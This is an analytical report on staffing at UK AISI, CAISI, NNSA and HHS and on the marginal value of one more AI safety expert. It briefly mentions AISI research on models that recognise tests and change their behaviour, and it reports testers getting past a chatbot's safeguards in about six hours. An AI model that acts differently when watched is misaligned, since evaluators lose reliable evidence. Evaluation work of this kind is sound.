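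UK AISI has no regulatory power, and companies do not tell its researchers how they train their best models, according to The New York Times. The researchers therefore have to judge a model mainly by what it does in tests. They have found a real problem if the model helps with a simulated attack, but a refusal may only mean that they have not found the right approach. The institute also studies whether models can recognise a test and change their behaviour, which would make reassuring results even less reliable.

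UK AISI still has unusually good access to models. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April 2026 but held back a public release, the institute was the only government body outside the US that could test it. The institute also tests models whose weights anyone can download, which requires no permission, and has published results for two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. A company could prevent it from testing an unreleased model by withdrawing cooperation.

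CAISI also relies on voluntary agreements. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced new agreements in May 2026 with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before release. A month later, President Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity that gave some of the most sensitive testing to other agencies. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency will develop classified tests of what advanced models can do in a cyberattack, according to a letter the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) sent to the White House. The NSA's director will decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

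The order only asks companies for early access, for up to 30 days before they release a model more widely. But in June 2026 the US government used much stronger powers to make Anthropic withdraw its latest models on national security grounds, according to Global Government Forum's *US forces Anthropic to shut down latest AI models*. The Brennan Center (2026), a law and policy institute, described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Claude Fable 5, the public version of Anthropic's most capable model. The US has therefore acted far more forcefully against an AI company than Britain has, despite having a much smaller testing centre. A government needs very few people to order a withdrawal, though it may need many to judge whether that is a good idea.

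### What the AI institutes have produced

UK AISI has tested more than 30 models since November 2023, or about one a month. The New York Times reported that the institute found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. Its specialists recently needed about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute passes such findings to the model's developer, which tries to fix the problem and reports back.

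This is fairly good evidence that developers use the findings, but weaker evidence that models become safe as a result. The claim that companies strengthen their systems comes from Xander Davies, who leads the testing team and has an interest in its success. The institute also keeps finding gaps in new models, either because the fixes don't carry over from one model to the next or because the testers find new weaknesses as quickly as companies repair the old ones.

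The institute runs two kinds of cybersecurity tests. The simpler kind checks individual skills at four levels of difficulty. The other places a model in a simulated computer network and measures whether it can plan and carry out a long attack by itself. In spring 2026, the institute found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI had become much faster at a 32-step attack that would usually take a skilled human 20 hours. Even if no company changes anything in response, governments can use such results to judge how soon their own networks will need better protection.

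The institute can also take its findings to ministers fairly directly. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also an AI adviser to the prime minister, and the institute works with Britain's national security agencies. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders can't easily tell which government decisions its tests have changed.

CAISI has published at least four evaluations of Chinese models since September 2025, the last of them together with UK AISI.

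| Date | Model | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek models | DeepSeek |
| November 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 (with UK AISI) | Moonshot AI |

These reports give buyers and officials information that the developers have little reason to publish. The first described security weaknesses in DeepSeek's models, and Budd thinks this helps American businesses avoid unsafe products. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the model was the most capable Chinese model at its release but was behind the leading American ones. The joint study of Kimi K3 found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

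CAISI published four reports in under a year, which is a respectable output for a centre with perhaps 20 to 45 people. It also tests American companies' models before release and doesn't publish most of the results, so the number of published evaluations is a poor measure of how much work either institute does.

### NNSA's shortage of supervisors

The best evidence that too few staff can limit what a government does comes from NNSA's federal employees, who supervise the contractors. In its 2024 audit, GAO reviewed two studies of how many of these federal employees NNSA needs. The 2018 study estimated that NNSA needed 1,928 full-time equivalents, 320 more than it had. The 2020 study estimated that it would need 2,369 by fiscal 2026, 684 more than it had at the time.

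GAO's shortfall of about 200 positions is the difference between those 2,369 and the 2,166 that NNSA planned to request for fiscal 2026. The difference between the estimate and the actual staff is much larger:

2,369 − 1,846 = 523 FTEs, or 22 percent of the estimated need

Even if Congress grants the fiscal 2027 request in full, NNSA will be 377 staff short of the need estimated in the 2020 study. The true need may be higher, because the study did not account for the Savannah River contract that NNSA has since taken over.

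The contractor workforce has grown much faster than the federal staff who oversee it. In fiscal 2018 there were roughly 40,000 contractor employees and 1,608 of these federal full-time equivalents, or about 25 to one. The ratio is now about 33 to one.

GAO reports that an internal NNSA review in 2020 looked at technical problems in two warhead modernisation programmes. The review found that the federal staff had too little capacity to check the contractors' technical decisions, which left some risks unaddressed and contributed to the failure of a key electrical component. GAO also reports that NNSA's staff did not notice cost and schedule problems on another large project early enough, which was part of the reason the agency later cancelled it.

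These cases are more convincing than a correlation between staff numbers and results, because the reviewers traced how thin supervision led to a particular failure. The estimate of 2,369 is weaker evidence, because an agency that studies its own needs has a reason to conclude that it should be bigger, although GAO judged the methods of both studies sound. The need could also fall if NNSA gives contractors more authority over their operations, which would leave federal staff with fewer decisions to make. An internal report from 2022 recommended that NNSA consider this change.

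Congress limited NNSA's federal staff until fiscal 2022, but NNSA often requested fewer people than the limit allowed, so the limit explains little about why it didn't ask for more. In fiscal 2020, it requested 1,753 FTEs when the limit was 1,890. Agency officials told GAO that the White House budget office restricted what they could request and that they could not hire and train so many people at once.

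They also had to replace the roughly 1,700 federal employees who left between fiscal 2013 and 2022, nearly as many as NNSA employed at any one time. About half of the departures were retirements. Officials in the nonproliferation office said the workload caused by the shortage made it harder to keep scientists and other technical staff. Such a shortage can therefore sustain itself for years, even when the agency is allowed to hire.

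### Dismissals and a furlough

On 13 February 2025, the Trump administration dismissed about 300 NNSA employees, roughly 15 percent of the agency's federal staff. After criticism from the public, experts and members of Congress, it decided to rehire almost all of them (Flatoff 2025, *NNSA Workers Fired, Rehired*).

The administration reversed itself too quickly for anyone to see what NNSA could do without these people. Contractors do most of the physical work on the nuclear arsenal, so that work would not have stopped the next day, although critics said the government had fired the staff who look after the arsenal. If the dismissals had stood, each federal employee would have had about 32 contractor employees to oversee instead of 28. The ratio has since reached 33 anyway, because the contractor workforce grew and NNSA lost federal staff in other ways.

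The second episode removed far more people, but only temporarily. During the government shutdown in October 2025, NNSA furloughed 1,400 federal employees and kept 400 at work without pay to protect lives and property. Nuclear Newswire's *NNSA furloughs 1,400 employees, pays contractors until end of month* (2025) reports that this was the first furlough in the agency's 25 years. The shutdown ended on 12 November, a little over three weeks after the furloughs began.

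The Department of Energy had enough money to pay the contractors until the end of October. For at least 11 days, the weapons sites kept their workforce while fewer than a quarter of the usual federal supervisors were on duty. This suggests that the contractors can manage everyday operations with few supervisors for a short time. It doesn't show that the 1,400 absent supervisors are unnecessary, because the problems that supervision is meant to prevent, such as a badly designed electrical component, can take years to appear.

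The work might have run out of money before a lack of supervision stopped it. The energy secretary, Chris Wright, said officials had found "creative ways" to keep paying more than 3,000 contractors in Nevada. The office that transports nuclear weapons had funds only until 27 October.

NNSA has begun to rebuild its workforce. Its April 2026 plan to hire about 100 federal employees, reported by the trade publication ExchangeMonitor, would fill less than a fifth of the gap of 523. The plan is too recent to have visibly affected the weapons programmes.

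### More people at Los Alamos

Los Alamos's reported workforce, by contrast, grew by 46 percent between fiscal 2022 and 2025, although part of the increase may come from changes in whom it counts. In July 2025, after six years of growth, the laboratory expected to hire 800 to 1,000 people in fiscal 2026, some of them to replace people who had retired or left (Mencinger, 2025, *Los Alamos National Laboratory says it's planning another hiring blitz in FY2026*).

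One purpose of this growth is to make plutonium pits. In October 2024, Los Alamos finished the current programme's first pit that met the standard for use in the stockpile. Federal law required at least 10 pits that year, 20 in 2025 and 30 in 2026, so the laboratory was well behind. It had made 11 pits of an older type in 2007, long before the present hiring surge. NNSA does not seem to publish yearly pit totals, so growth in staff and output can't be compared year by year.

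On the available evidence, several thousand extra employees did not quickly produce many pits. Greg Mello, who campaigns against the programme, wrote in comments republished with Mencinger's article that the laboratory was struggling with this new task. The laboratory has had to install and test new equipment in a working plutonium building from the 1970s, and extra staff can't use a production line that isn't ready. Many of the new employees also do other work, so slow pit production doesn't show that the hiring achieved nothing.

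Training adds a further delay, because recruits in some nuclear programmes need three years to become basically competent. A person who joined in 2025 may not be fully useful until 2028, so the hiring surge can't be judged fairly before then.

Fast growth has also strained housing around Los Alamos, and a housing shortage can limit hiring even when the budget is generous. The laboratory took in nearly 2,000 interns in summer 2025, and some reportedly camped in the nearby forests because they could not find housing. The laboratory's director of community partnerships called student housing a critical need.

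Sandia planned to reduce its staff by 1 to 3 percent in the same year, mainly because it expected a much smaller budget increase. Staff numbers at the laboratories tend to rise and fall with their budgets. So if output at Los Alamos improves, it will be hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the new staff and how much from the equipment that Congress paid for at the same time.

### Cuts at the health department

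The US health department, HHS, lost 19 percent of its employees between fiscal 2024 and December 2025. ASPR shrank by 9 percent, from 5,123 people to 4,679, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Ranked* (2026), which uses federal personnel data.

These totals are about five times ASPR's 950 budgeted FTEs, probably because they include most of the occasional employees the agency calls up only for disasters. The regular staff seem to have shrunk faster, by about 175 people, or 16 percent, judging by the department's shutdown plans. If everyone else in the personnel data is an occasional employee, that group shrank by only about 7 percent.

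Any effect of the cuts on what ASPR produced is hard to find. BARDA missed its fiscal 2025 target for emergency authorisations, but countermeasures take many years to develop, so a trial or contract from long before the cuts could easily be the cause.

Political decisions changed BARDA's work more visibly than staff losses did. In August 2025, HHS announced that it was winding down 22 BARDA projects on mRNA vaccines, worth nearly $500 million, which even a fully staffed BARDA could not have continued. If the US gets fewer new vaccines over the next few years, this decision will be a more likely cause than the loss of about 175 people across ASPR.

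Cuts elsewhere in the department may affect BARDA more than its own cuts. The FDA, which has to approve BARDA's products, lost 21 percent of its staff, leaving 16,602 people in December 2025. If reviews now take longer, a vaccine could reach the stockpile later even if BARDA finished its work on time. CDC lost 24 percent of its staff. Using the new figures for CDC and its small sister agency would lower the broadest count of US biodefense staff from 25,600 to about 21,900.

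Approvals are a poor test of recent staff cuts because they depend on so much earlier work. The time BARDA takes to award a contract would be a better test, since its own employees do most of that work. If the average time rose soon after employees left, and no new rules had slowed the process, the staff shortage would be a plausible cause. Without such a comparison, the evidence does not show whether the cuts reduced ASPR's output.

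### CAISI without a director

CAISI's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025, when it was still called the US AI Safety Institute. Others have left too, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), but there is no public count. The centre nevertheless published two evaluations in autumn 2025.

Its leadership became even less stable in 2026. In April the administration removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic AI researcher, after four days as director, according to a letter from the Democratic representative Ro Khanna (2026) to the commerce secretary. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that his resignation was confirmed on 20 July. The Commerce Department gave no reason and made the head of NIST acting director, according to *Federal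 AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris). The department expected to name a permanent successor within weeks but had not done so by November.

Technical work continued during these changes. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers a model that Moonshot AI released on 16 July, four days before news of Fall's resignation. The testers could evidently finish a study at short notice without stable leadership, but this is only modest evidence of CAISI's own capacity because UK AISI may have done much of the work.

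An instruction from the White House had a clearer effect on CAISI's public output. In June 2026, officials told the centre to pause its public reports while the government carried out the new executive order, according to a Wall Street Journal story that Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarises. CAISI was still supposed to test models internally and work with other agencies. It published the Kimi K3 study in July despite the pause, but by November it had stopped publishing its research.

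Fall's resignation can't have caused the pause, because the instruction came about six weeks earlier. Staff losses are also an unlikely cause, since CAISI had published a study in May. This is the clearest of these episodes in which a government team's public output fell because of a decision about its powers, not because of its size. It doesn't show that the team was doing less, since some of its work may have become secret.

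The change may still reduce what the country as a whole can do. Khanna complained that CAISI no longer publishes findings on censorship and propaganda in Chinese models, although the administration's own AI plan told it to study both. Budd, from the other party, argued that open results help outside researchers and companies with their own tests. A hospital trying to choose a safe model won't see a classified report, even if the report is useful to the NSA.

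Other agencies may have gained some of the capacity that CAISI lost. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that some officials believe the executive order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing. Morris also notes that CAISI was not among the agencies listed for "Gold Eagle", a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities and for access to certain advanced models. If the NSA has hired testers, American testing capacity could have grown while the country's best-known testing centre became less visible.

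UK AISI's technical team roughly quadrupled between February 2024 and June 2026, but the effect of this growth is also hard to interpret. The institute published its findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced the model, which the smaller team of 2024 would probably have found much harder. However, the institute also had more computing power by then, and a team of any size would have needed Anthropic's permission to test the model.

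### What the bills in Congress would change

Members of Congress want the government's testers to rely less on voluntary cooperation. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of them law, as they stood on 4 December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, require evaluations of advanced AI and let the government block dangerous models.

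| Proposal | Main sponsors | Who would test the models | Main power |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Block unsafe models and limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Schiff | Independent organisations | Approve each advanced model before release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Trahan | Independent organisations | Block dangerous models, without binding federal safety standards |

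The SAFE AI Act would change the government's own workforce the most. Its evaluators would test models before a company used them even internally, which requires people on site. Putting ten evaluators at each of the five or so leading AI companies would take about 50 people, more than CAISI's entire estimated staff, and ten is a low number for a company that may release several models a year.

Recruiting them could take time. Many of UK AISI's staff gave up far higher pay at AI companies to join. At UK AISI's pace of about three technical hires a month, the US could hire about 54 people in the 18 months between the SAFE AI Act becoming law and most of its measures coming into force. The commerce secretary's power to issue emergency orders halting a model would start almost immediately, so at first the secretary would have to rely on the testers the government already had.

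The other two bills resemble BARDA's approach, since people outside the government would do most of the testing. The federal headcount could then stay small while a much larger private workforce examined the models. The government would still need employees who could tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, and NNSA's experience suggests that it could easily have too few. A company that chose and paid its own evaluator would also have an interest in choosing a lenient one.

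The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that an earlier proposal for compulsory tests would have real force only if CAISI had enough staff and tools to keep up with every major release. It adds that, because there are only about five companies to cover, government tests could be faster and more independent than tests by a new industry of private evaluators. That argument favours the approach in the SAFE AI Act, but it would weaken if many more companies started to build frontier models.

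The bills' prospects are uncertain. Only the SAFE AI Act now has a Republican sponsor. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the original FRONTIER Act with Lori Trahan in July 2026. That version would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version, although Trahan says they are still talking.

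That first version came from a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework so far but thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws on AI. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, which removes Bullock's main objection but may lose the votes of members of Congress who want a single national rule.

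Bills that the current Congress has not passed when it ends in early January 2027 will lapse. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, possibly with different powers and deadlines. The White House has told the leading developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December 2026, so private evaluators may be working well before Congress decides whether the government should employ its own.

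## What is one more expert worth in a small workforce and in a large one?

One more researcher in an AI safety team of 100 may be worth 600 times as much as one more worker among 60,000, but only if benefits level off quickly as a workforce grows and nobody outside the team works on the same problem. Roughly 1,500 to 1,900 people work on AI safety at governments, companies and nonprofits, and counting all of them lowers the advantage to between 30 and 40 times. If benefits also level off more slowly, it falls to less than ten times. The advantage can disappear if an equally good person would have taken the job instead.

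### The neglectedness argument

The neglectedness argument assumes that the people who come first take the easiest and most useful tasks. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* turns this idea into a calculation for people choosing a career. It multiplies three quantities:

benefit of one extra person = benefit of solving the whole problem × share of the problem that a doubling of effort would solve × 1/N

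N is the number of people already working in the field. One person adds 1 percent to a workforce of 100 but one six-hundredth of a percent to a workforce of 60,000. If the first two quantities are the same in both fields, a hire into the smaller field does 600 times as much good.

The formula doesn't explain why a doubling should have the same effect in a small field as in a large one. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a reason. He assumed that a field contains many separate problems, that some are thousands of times harder than others, and that the hard ones are no more useful to solve than the easy ones. Imagine ten problems that take one year of work each, ten that take ten years each, and ten that take 100. The first ten cost 10 years of work in total, the next ten cost 100 and the last ten cost 1,000. Each tenfold increase in effort solves about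 ten more problems, so the benefit grows with the logarithm of the effort:

benefit = k × ln N

benefit of the next person = k × ln(N + 1) − k × ln N ≈ k/N

The constant k measures how much a field gains from growth, and each doubling of the field's workforce adds about 0.69k. If k is the same for AI safety and nuclear weapons, doubling UK AISI's technical staff from 100 to 200 would do as much good as doubling the US nuclear complex's workforce from 60,000 to 120,000.

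Cotton-Barratt tested the logarithmic rule with spreadsheet models in which people work on every problem at once because they can't tell which are easy. The rule predicts that doubling total effort halves the value of extra effort. In one model with 100 problems, that value fell by a factor of 1.4, and with 200 problems spread over a wider range of difficulty, it fell by a factor of 1.9. He concluded that the rule is a good approximation in the middle of a field's development but can fail near the beginning or end. UK AISI is three years old, so it may well still be in the period when the rule is least reliable.

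The nuclear complex fits the theory even less well. The theory is about problems that only have to be solved once, but much of the work on warheads has to be repeated every year because tritium decays, parts age and buildings need guarding, so the 60,000th worker may be doing a job as necessary as the 100th worker's.

The theory also concerns all the effort ever put into a field, whereas N is usually the current staff. Eighty years of nuclear weapons work at 60,000 people a year would be 4.8 million person-years. UK AISI's technical staff had done about 150 person-years by June 2026, judging by its published staff numbers. The ratio is 32,000 for total effort but 600 for current staff, so the result depends heavily on which is counted, and the slogan "work on neglected problems" leaves that open.

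### Steeper and flatter curves

A more flexible formula lets the benefit level off at different speeds:

benefit = k × N^a

advantage of the smaller field = 600^(1 − a)

If a is 1, every person adds the same amount and a small field has no advantage. As a falls toward 0, extra people add less, and the small field's advantage rises toward 600, the figure from the logarithmic rule.

| Value of a | Advantage of a hire into 100 over a hire into 60,000 |
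|---|---|
| Close to 0 (logarithmic) | 600 |
| 0.2 | 167 |
| 0.33 | 71 |
| 0.5 | 24 |
| 0.625 | 11 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 1 |

Even people who rely on this kind of reasoning use different curves for different purposes. According to *Pareto-Distributed Opportunities Imply Isoelastic Utility*, the funder Open Philanthropy tends to treat returns to its grants as logarithmic, but in 2021 it used a much flatter curve, with an a of 0.625, for GiveWell, which recommends charities. One more expert would be worth 600 times as much in the smaller workforce as in the larger one on the logarithmic curve, and 11 times as much on the flatter curve.

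### What economists have measured

Economists who study research have tried to estimate a similar exponent. *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (Jones 2021) models the rate at which an economy finds new ideas as depending on the number of researchers raised to a power, λ. Doubling the number of researchers may less than double the number of discoveries, because separate teams may make the same discovery. Economists call this duplication "stepping on toes", and a λ of 1 means there is none. Jones allows any λ above zero and doesn't choose a specific value.

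Sequeira and Neves (*Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge*, 2020) combined the published estimates and found an average of about 0.2. If that applied here, the advantage of the smaller workforce would be 167. They also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that journals are more likely to print some results than others. Estimates tended to be higher when researchers measured effort in labour, as a headcount does, so 167 is probably too high even by this method.

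The individual estimates collected in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) include values from 0.10 to 0.85, which would put the advantage between about 3 and 320. Several come from studies of patents, and a safety institute produces hardly any patents.

Jones also uses a long-run exponent of one-third, which gives an advantage of 71. This exponent describes how the number of researchers eventually affects average income, given that new ideas become harder to find. He chose one-third for a rough calculation and says other values are possible.

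None of these numbers is easy to apply to government safety work. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain that the exponent is hard to estimate even for ordinary research, partly because it is unclear whom to count. For progress in computer chess, one could count the people who work on the best programs or everyone in the world who works on game-playing software, and in a young field the narrow count can grow much faster. AI safety has the same problem. UK AISI's technical staff grew by nearly 80 percent a year between May 2024 and June 2026, while the number of people across technical AI safety organisations has grown by about 21 percent a year.

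Erdil and colleagues also found that, in many cases, no measure of research effort explained progress better than assuming effort made no difference. Few people believe that researchers are useless, so it is more likely that the data are too poor to show their effect. The data for AI safety are even worse, because nobody can observe how much an institute has reduced the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

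As Jones emphasises, any number of people can use the same idea at once. If UK AISI invents a better test for dangerous abilities, the American and Japanese institutes can use it too, without having to invent it again. In weapons production, machinists still have to make each plutonium pit separately. This difference is a good reason to expect stronger diminishing returns in AI research than in weapons production, and it makes a single value of a for both fields hard to defend.

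### When a small group gains from growing

So far, each new person has added less than the last. In a very small group, each may add more, because a newcomer also makes the others more productive.

Kenna and Berche looked for this effect in British universities in *Critical mass and the dependency of research quality on group size* (2010). They used 2008 assessments in which expert panels sorted the research of groups in dozens of subjects into quality levels. They turned each group's results into one score, using the weights the government used to distribute funding, and compared the scores with group size.

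In most subjects, research quality per person rose with group size up to a point, then rose much more slowly or not at all. The proposed explanation is that researchers benefit from talking to each other. A group of N people has N(N − 1)/2 possible pairs, but nobody can work closely with an unlimited number of colleagues, so beyond some size the group splits into smaller ones.

The fitted line also shows where to put a new researcher. Below the breakpoint C:

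quality per person = p + qN

total output = pN + qN²

gain from one more person ≈ p + 2qN

Above the breakpoint, if quality no longer rises, each new person adds about p + qC. A group below the breakpoint therefore gains more from a new person than a group above it once its size, N, is greater than C/2. Kenna and Berche call C/2 the critical mass. They estimated it at two people or fewer in pure mathematics, 6.2 in applied mathematics, 12.7 in physics and 20.4 in medical sciences. Computer science had three plausible values, 5.6, 16.3 and 24.6, perhaps because it contains several kinds of research with different habits.

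The term "critical mass" suggests a sharper threshold than the data support. *Academic research groups* (Berche, Holovatch and colleagues, 2015), co-written by both original researchers, stresses that quality does not jump at the critical mass and that some small groups outperform large ones. It adds that citation-based studies found no evidence for the older idea that groups below a certain size can't do good research. Good groups also attract money and people, so quality may lead to size rather than the reverse. Kenna and Berche argue that this can't be the main explanation, because quality would then keep rising with size, but they had no experiment that could rule it out.

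UK AISI has 100 technical staff, well above all these thresholds, although a specialist team within it may not be. CAISI, with perhaps 20 to 45 people, could easily have teams below the thresholds. If 20 people worked in four equal teams on cyberattacks, biology, chemistry and foreign models, each team would have five members, fewer than the lowest estimate for computer science.

An S-shaped curve describes such a case. Suppose a testing centre has a fixed job to do and completes this share of it:

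share completed = 100 × N² ÷ (N² + 60²) percent

| Staff | Share of the job completed | Added by the next hire |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.7 percent | 0.30 points |
| 20 | 10 percent | 0.91 points |
| 35 | 25 percent | 1.08 points |
| 100 | 74 percent | 0.39 points |
| 300 | 96 percent | 0.02 points |

The numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible for work that needs secure computers, legal advice and several kinds of expert before it can produce anything. The next hire is worth most in a workforce of 35, and slightly less in a workforce of five than in one of 100. A government that started a new institute with five people because the field was neglected would gain little unless it planned to keep hiring.

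Some evidence suggests that whole fields can follow such a curve too. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* that research productivity had fallen in nearly every area they studied, from computer chips to soybeans. But in two categories of cancer research, it rose substantially between 1975 and the mid-1980s before it declined. They suggest that in some areas ideas may become easier to find at first. 80,000 Hours thinks increasing returns are more common inside organisations than across a whole problem. A field may have too few people even while its smallest institute is too small to use another person well.

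### Who else works on the problem

The original comparison sets N at 100, the technical staff of one institute, but N should include everyone whose work the new person might duplicate. By a rough count from September 2025, AI safety organisations worldwide have about 1,100 full-time equivalents, about 600 in technical work and 500 in policy, advocacy and similar roles. About 970 of the 1,100 are outside government bodies.

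This figure is probably too low. It covers organisations that describe themselves as working on AI safety, so it misses many university researchers who do similar work under another name, and it includes few Chinese groups. It counts only 40 technical safety staff at Anthropic, all of them studying how models work internally. Other errors inflate the figure, because one organisation appears twice and some of the listed research centres spend much of their time on other questions about AI.

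If the whole group has grown at the 21 percent a year estimated for technical staff, it had about 1,230 people by December 2026. Adding the 300 to 650 at government institutes gives roughly 1,500 to 1,900. Since October 2026, outside evaluators from organisations such as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, have also worked inside AI companies. They are on their own employers' payrolls, so adding them separately would count them twice.

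If the workforce is 1,500 people instead of 100, one more expert adds 40 times as much as one more in the nuclear complex on the logarithmic curve, down from 600 times. On the power curve with exponent a, the same expert adds 19 times as much if a is 0.2, about 6 times if a is 0.5, and twice as much if a is 0.8.

The nuclear count needs a similar adjustment. Someone who wants to prevent nuclear proliferation and terrorism joins the 3,000 to 6,000 Americans who already do that at the main weapons sites, not the 54,000 or so who work on warheads. AI safety's advantage is then only a factor of about two to four, even on the steepest curve in the table. Counting other countries' inspectors and nonproliferation staff would raise that advantage again. The advantage over US biodefense, which has perhaps a few thousand people, would be about the same.

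80,000 Hours' scoring rules also support this, because users are meant to consider both money and staff and go by whichever makes the problem look more crowded. UK AISI is small in staff but less so in money, and the nuclear complex without naval reactors has about 260 times UK AISI's budget. Under these rules, a comparison of the two should start from 260.

### The size and difficulty of the problem

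All of these calculations assume that k is the same for each problem, but it need not be. It combines how much good solving a problem would do with how much of the problem a doubling of effort would solve. Suppose that ending the danger from AI would do ten times as much good as ending the danger from nuclear weapons, but that doubling the effort would solve only a tenth as large a share of the AI problem. The two differences would cancel out, and k would be equal. If the AI problem were just as solvable as the nuclear one, the advantage of working on it would be ten times larger than with equal k.

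*Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that the second factor, solvability, has a limited range. If each doubling of effort has a 10 percent chance of solving one problem, a problem ten times harder would need ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the resources, for the same chance. The post argues that humanity could do at least that well on most problems that are solvable at all, so solvability would usually differ by a factor of 100 to 1,000 at most.

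That limit still allows a wide range, since a hundredfold difference could reduce the original 600 to 6 or raise it to 60,000. The argument also assumes logarithmic returns, so someone who doubts them has no reason to accept it.

For some people, one of the two constants is negative. A disarmament advocate who thinks new warheads make war more likely would say that an extra worker at a pit factory does harm. The ratio of 600 is then meaningless, because it divides a benefit by a harm.

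### The person and the post

The formula treats workers as interchangeable, but employers hire particular people for particular jobs. 80,000 Hours suggests that the top performers in a field often have 10 to 100 times the impact of the median performer. If so, the choice between two candidates can matter as much as the choice between two fields. Erdil and colleagues mention that the next researcher to join a growing field may be less productive than the average researcher already there.

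AI safety employers seem to want people well above the average applicant. BlueDot's *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that the main hiring difficulty was finding people who can lead work independently and who care deeply about the risks. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) covers 69 jobs open at eight organisations on 17 June 2026. Nearly half had a senior title, and only 6 percent, or about four jobs, were open to people early in their careers. Employers fill many senior jobs without advertising them, so the true share of senior posts may be higher.

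AI safety has plenty of beginners, but experienced people who could supervise them are scarce. Research fellowships in the field will probably produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, more than the whole field employed at the last count, and many of the programmes accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants. If a team has three managers who can each supervise five juniors, a sixteenth junior adds little, but a fourth manager lets the team take on five more. Whether a field is crowded or neglected can therefore depend on the job.

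This matters because someone who takes a job may only displace another candidate. The gain from choosing one applicant over the alternative is roughly:

gain = v − (p × w)

Here v is the value of the applicant's work, w is the value of the runner-up's work, and p is the chance that the employer would otherwise have filled the post. For a junior job with many good applicants, v might be 100, w 95 and p 95 percent, which gives a gain of about 10. For a senior job that might stay empty, with v still 100 but w at 60 and p at 50 percent, the gain is 70. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show that the gain from a hire can be 90 percent smaller than the value of the applicant's work, even before accounting for the size of the field.

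The calculation leaves out what the runner-up does next. The field may still gain one person if the runner-up takes another AI safety job and displaces someone who then does the same, but not if the runner-up returns to an unrelated career. A government that funds an additional post avoids most of this problem, because it adds a job as well as a candidate. Neglectedness is therefore a stronger reason for a government to fund a post than for a person to apply for one.

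### What employers say, and what they pay

The most direct evidence would be a survey of how much money employers would give up to keep a new hire, but recent surveys mostly cover other questions. Barnes (2025), in *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For*, asked the heads of leading organisations whom they planned to hire and which qualities were hardest to find. MATS, which runs a fellowship for AI safety researchers, interviewed funders, companies, nonprofits and government bodies about their needs, and describes the result as a summary of impressions. Such answers show which skills are scarce, but a scarce skill isn't necessarily worth a lot.

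A few people have tried to put a price on AI safety work. Respondents in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* valued a typical journalist who covers AI at 1.2 times a typical technical researcher and 1.7 times a typical policy specialist. They valued 13 technical academics about as much as $8.1 million for a good grantmaker, or roughly $620,000 per academic. One reader wasn't sure whether the academics' figure was for a year of work.

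Survey respondents would have accepted the same 13 academics in place of a 5 percent improvement in US policy on AI. Another reader, who admitted to a bias, found this trade-off implausible because the US government can make rules that bind all the leading AI companies. If the critic is right, *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* greatly undervalues experts who can change what a government does, and an official at CAISI might be worth many academics.

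A student's model in *What is the expected value of working on AI safety?* estimates that one worker's contribution is equivalent to donating a few million dollars a year. That is several times what UK AISI spends per employee. But the estimate depends heavily on inputs that nobody knows, so it mainly shows what assumptions are needed to reach such a figure.

Government pay doesn't reliably show how much one more expert is worth, because civil service rules set salaries within narrow limits even when an employer would be willing to pay more. An employee at the top of UK AISI's pay range below senior level (£145,000) costs roughly $220,000 with the pension contribution, compared with an average of $246,000 for NNSA's federal staff. If pay reflected the value of the next person, the two would be worth about the same, and a ratio of 600 would be absurd.

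A pay limit also affects how replaceable people are. AI companies pay far more than UK AISI, so the institute probably has fewer strong applicants for its hardest jobs than it would at market salaries. A post is then more likely to stay empty if the best candidate turns it down. A specialist with rare skills could therefore make a large difference by accepting the job, though at a much lower salary.

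### When AI systems do part of the work

The value of another person also depends on how much of the work AI systems can do. For research in general, Jones considers both the case where AI makes researchers more productive and the case where it replaces them, and the formulas give quite different results.

If AI systems do the same work as people, they increase N. An institute with 100 researchers and AI systems that do the work of another 900 has a workforce of 1,000, and on the logarithmic curve the next person is worth a tenth of what they would be without the AI systems. Differences between fields shrink too. If AI systems added the equivalent of 10,000 workers to both UK AISI and the nuclear complex, one more person at UK AISI would be worth about 7 times as much as one more in the nuclear complex, down from 600 times.

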